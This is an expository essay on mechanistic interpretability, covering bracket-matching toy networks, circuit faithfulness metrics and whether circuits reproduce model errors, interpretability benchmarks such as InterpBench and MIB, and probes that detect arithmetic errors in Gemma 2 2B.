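Suppose a network has to classify sequences of brackets as well formed or not, where well formed means that every opening bracket is matched by a later closing bracket. A simple rule is to accept any sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The exceptions are sequences such as ")(", where the numbers match but the order is wrong. Accepting one of these is like saying "holded" instead of "held", because both errors are what a simple rule would produce for an exception.

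The first of three rival programs compares the total numbers of opening and closing brackets. The second also requires the first bracket to be an opening one. The third compares the totals and also checks that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones.

| Sequence | Totals only | Totals and first bracket | Totals and full order |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | accept | accept | accept |
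| ((() | reject | reject | reject |
| )(() | accept | reject | reject |
|)( | accept | accept | reject |

The first two sequences can't distinguish the programs, but the last two separate all three.

A network that rejects both of the last two may have learned the full rule. It then makes no errors, and its answers can't show whether it has separate parts. It might have two checks, one for totals and one for order. Or it might have a single check that cancels every matched pair and rejects the sequence if anything is left over. To tell these designs apart, the researcher has to predict what damage would do. In this table, the weakened single check tolerates up to two leftover brackets:

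| Sequence | Left after cancelling | Order check removed | Totals check removed | Single check weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
|)(() | )( | accept | reject | accept |
| )))((( | )))((( | accept | reject | reject |
| (()()( | (( | reject | accept | accept |
| (((((( | (((((( | reject | accept | reject |

All four sequences are badly formed, so every "accept" is an error. The errors depend on the kind of fault if there are two checks, and on its size if there is only one. The researcher has to specify the damage in advance, because otherwise a supporter of the single check could suppose afterwards that the damage happened to affect only leftover closing brackets. Other parts of the network may also compensate for the damage and hide some of these errors.

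### Brackets in trained networks

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on this task. They left every sequence with equal totals but the wrong order out of the training data, so the data fitted both the totals rule and the full rule. *Patterning* (2026) uses the same kind of omitted sequence to tell which rule a network has learned.

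All the networks scored at least 99% on familiar kinds of sequence. On 1,000 of the omitted sequences, most networks either accepted nearly all of them or rejected most of them. A small third group accepted those that began with an opening bracket.

Li and colleagues suggest that the third group learned a first-bracket shortcut early in training, then suppressed it on familiar sequences but not on unfamiliar ones. The program that checks both the totals and the first bracket is a simpler description, and it gives the same answers as this group on both kinds of sequence. But some networks that ended up comparing totals had earlier gone through a first-bracket phase, which is consistent with a leftover shortcut.

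The researchers also found attention heads that distinguished the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Networks with such heads usually rejected misordered sequences, so the heads were natural candidates for an order check. To test them, the researchers forced every head in a network to attend equally to all earlier tokens.

The result depended on the type of head. Some heads consistently attended to the places where the order was wrong. In networks with these heads, the ablation made the network accept more misordered sequences, as expected if the heads were checking order. Other heads attended to those places only if closing brackets still outnumbered opening ones at the end of the sequence. In networks with these heads, the ablation made the network reject more misordered sequences, so the heads had been making it worse at applying the rule they seemed to implement.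 Ablating heads one at a time gave the same pattern. An earlier paper, *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), had argued mathematically that attention patterns alone are too flexible to identify a mechanism, even in a two-layer transformer that handles brackets.

On familiar sequences, the ablation reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensated. A simpler explanation is that familiar sequences don't need an order check. Comparing the totals is enough, and a head that attends equally to every bracket can still compare them. Either way, a researcher who ablated the heads before building the right test sequences would have seen almost no effect.

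The small loss also fits a removed order check better than a weakened single check. A weakened single check should have started to accept familiar sequences with two extra opening brackets. This evidence is only suggestive, because the average includes networks that compared totals and had no order check to remove.

### Should a circuit make the model's mistakes?

A proposed circuit predicts the model's answers, so it should reproduce the wrong ones too. If it gives the right answer where the model is wrong, it has left out whatever caused the mistake. The circuit may then look like a single rule even though the model also uses something else.

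The usual measure of a circuit's quality, **faithfulness**, doesn't check this directly. In the version used by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the experimenter runs the circuit with everything outside it ablated and calculates:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is the average gap between the logit of the correct answer and the logit of the answer that would be correct for an altered prompt. "Empty" means the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit's average gap equals the full model's.

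A circuit can match a model's average performance without reproducing any of its errors. Suppose the model scores the right answer 3 higher than the wrong one on 95 prompts and 1 lower on the other 5, so its average gap is 2.80. A circuit scores the right answer 2.9 higher on the 95 prompts and 1 higher on the other 5, so its average gap is 2.805. If the empty circuit's average gap is 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 1.002, even though it answers correctly on all 5 prompts that the model gets wrong.

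The definition in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) compares the circuit with the model on each prompt before averaging, so differences in opposite directions can't cancel. But rare errors still count for little. In this example, the average difference is 0.195, and it would still be 0.095 if the circuit matched all five errors perfectly.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured agreement on right and wrong answers separately. One of their tests used GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, where the model chooses between two names. It chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The table compares a circuit that earlier researchers found by hand with circuits from three automatic search methods, using average activity to replace everything outside the circuit:

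| Circuit | Faithfulness | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

With only two names to choose from, random guessing would reproduce half of GPT-2's errors. The circuit found by hand reproduced 15.2% of them and chose the correct name in the rest. It seems to explain GPT-2's correct answers well but its errors poorly.

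Close logits could explain part of the gap between the last two columns. Models tend to make errors when two answers have similar logits, and a small difference between circuit and model can then change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers whose logits were equally close. For a small circuit in Llama-3.1 8B on difficult science questions, agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7% in this comparison, below the 54.9% agreement on errors. On the names task, a gap remained for every circuit in the table.

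The automatic methods compared the circuit's full output with the model's, including on prompts the model got wrong, but these made up only about 1% of the total. When the researchers gave errors half the total weight in ACDC, average agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. A circuit can also match errors less well than correct answers when errors are common. On the same science questions, Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38.4% of the prompts used to find its circuit, but a circuit with 1% of the model's connections matched 80.3% of its correct answers and only 54.4% of its errors.

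### Putting the missing errors back

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) warned that a faithful circuit can lack important components, including ones that make the model perform worse. To look for such components, Zhang and colleagues added attention heads at particular positions to the circuit found by hand. They chose additions that helped the circuit reproduce the model's errors without losing many correct answers. They then tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong.

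The original circuit reproduced 14.2% of the model's errors, and the extended one reproduced 75.1%. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Size alone does not explain the improvement, because random extensions with a similar structure reproduced only 17% to 41% of the errors. This comparison was needed because the extension made 63 additions to a circuit of 26 heads, and a big enough circuit will always reproduce the model's errors as it approaches the whole model. Biasing the original circuit towards the wrong name reproduced only 20%, so the additions had captured something about which prompts the model gets wrong.

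Some of the errors depended on a word that should have been irrelevant. In a prompt containing "gave a bone to", the researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from "bone" with information from "snack". Substitutions like this restored the correct name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

They also took the extended circuit's altered versions of the signals that normally stop the model from repeating the subject's name, and patched them into the original circuit. The original heads then wrote the wrong name in 120 of the 137 cases, so most of these errors don't require a separate route for writing wrong names. The same heads write right and wrong names, depending on their input. A researcher who had inferred a second name-writing route from the errors would probably have been wrong.

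A circuit that reproduces a model's errors may still not be the model's mechanism, since several circuits can fit the same behaviour. Checking whether a circuit reproduces the errors can therefore count against it more easily than confirm it.

### Choosing between circuits

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper with some of the same authors, tested whether the more faithful of two equally large circuits is the better one. On most tasks, the researchers judged a circuit by how often it gave the model's answer, right or wrong, on new prompts. For circuits from four search methods on four language-model tasks, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, even when the researchers replaced activity outside the circuit in the same way for both measurements.

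These mistakes were usually small, lowering agreement by 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average. They were more serious with other kinds of ablation. For Edge-SP, a method related to Edge Pruning, replacing activity outside the circuit with zeros raised the rate of wrong choices from 13.2% to 42.9% and the average loss of agreement to 11.75 points.

Geng and colleagues attribute these wrong choices to the ablation, because changing everything around a circuit gives its components unusual inputs. They selected 100 cases in which the worse circuit had scored better on faithfulness, including on new prompts, and restored some of the model's original signals around the two circuits. The better circuit then scored better in 96 cases. This supports their explanation, although they tried up to 50 sets of signals for each case.

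Their measure of agreement doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. On a task a model nearly always gets right, a circuit can score 99% without reproducing any of the model's errors, so the split that Zhang and colleagues recommend is still necessary.

### Networks with known circuits

The best way to check a diagnosis is to use a network whose mechanism the researchers already know. A tool called Tracr makes such networks by compiling a program into a transformer's weights. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that these networks are quite unlike trained ones, since most of their weights are zero.

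InterpBench contains 86 small transformers that are more realistic. The researchers assigned each step of a known program to a component of the network. During training, they replaced a component's activity on one input with its activity on another, made the same swap in the program, and adjusted the network until the outputs agreed. They also swapped activity in components with no assigned step, and trained the network so that those swaps had no effect.

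The main networks were trained until they passed both tests on all the validation data, so they probably make too few errors for a diagnosis. One solution is to build errors into the program. A researcher could train one network on each of the three bracket programs, hide the labels, and ask other people to identify the programs from the networks' answers.

Every step in these networks also has its own component, so testing a diagnosis on them could show how often it misses separate parts, but not how often it mistakes a blend for separate parts. A fair test would need networks with a known blended mechanism as well.

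Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, from one network of this kind and four pretrained models. On the network with the known circuit, the best search method ranked a random connection from the circuit above a random connection from outside it 81% of the time.

Another part of MIB comes close to the fifth step of the procedure. If a model has a separate signal for carrying, patching that signal from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should remove the carry and change the answer from 42 to 32. One method searched for directions in the model's activity with this effect. At the best layer, the outputs matched the predictions for 65% of pairs in Llama-3.1 8B, but only 35% in Gemma-2 2B. The same method did much better with a signal for the position of the right answer in multiple-choice questions, scoring 84% and 88%. A separate carry signal therefore seems less plausible,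 particularly in Gemma, although the search may have missed it.

That part of MIB excludes every example the model gets wrong, so it can't test whether the carry signal explains the model's ordinary errors. Mueller and colleagues mention explaining failures as a possible extension. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition based on MIB. The competition scored circuits by faithfulness and scored proposed signals by the effects of interventions. InterpBench, MIB and the competition all evaluate methods for looking inside a network, so their scores don't show how often a diagnosis based on errors is right.

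### When a model contains the right answer

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied a small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it added three-digit numbers. They chose 800 sums so that about half of the model's answers had the wrong first digit. They trained simple probes on the model's activity at the equals sign, just before it answered.

In the last few layers, one probe identified the digit the model was about to write with about 92% accuracy. Another identified the correct digit more than 90% of the time. It can't just have been reading the model's answer, because that answer was right only half the time.

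A single quantity could explain both results, so they don't show that one component works out the right answer and another spoils it. Suppose the model represents 602 as 6.02 hundreds but, because of a small bias, writes a 6 only when this number is above 6.05. It therefore writes 5. A probe trained on correct answers can learn a cut-off of 6.00, and one trained on the model's answers can learn 6.05. We can test this explanation by checking whether the errors occur just above multiples of 100 and are nearly always one too small.

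The probe might also be doing the addition itself. Sun and colleagues argue against this because probes could read the digits of both numbers at layer 5, mostly with at least 95% accuracy, but could reliably identify the answer only in much later layers. This is reasonable evidence, though later layers might just arrange the digits in a form that is easier for a probe to add. Sun and colleagues think the probes are more likely to be refining "partial, noisy information" that the model fails to use fully than reading a clean, stored copy of the right answer.

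The signal was much more useful for finding errors than for correcting them. Detectors built from these probes, or trained directly to spot errors, were mostly over 90% accurate at judging whether the first digit would be right. Without further training, they were about 85% accurate on the steps of word problems. In a test on 685 steps, one detector flagged 200, of which 178 were wrong. The researchers then told the model that each flagged step looked suspicious and asked it to try again. With the most successful wording, the model corrected only 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged.

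The low success rate doesn't show that the right answer was missing, because the researchers told the model only that it might be wrong, not which digit the probe had read. A more direct test would be to change the signal for the correct digit inside the model. If that signal belongs to a separate component that the output ignores, the model should still write the same wrong digit. If the model has only one estimate, raising it slightly should turn the wrong digit into the right one.
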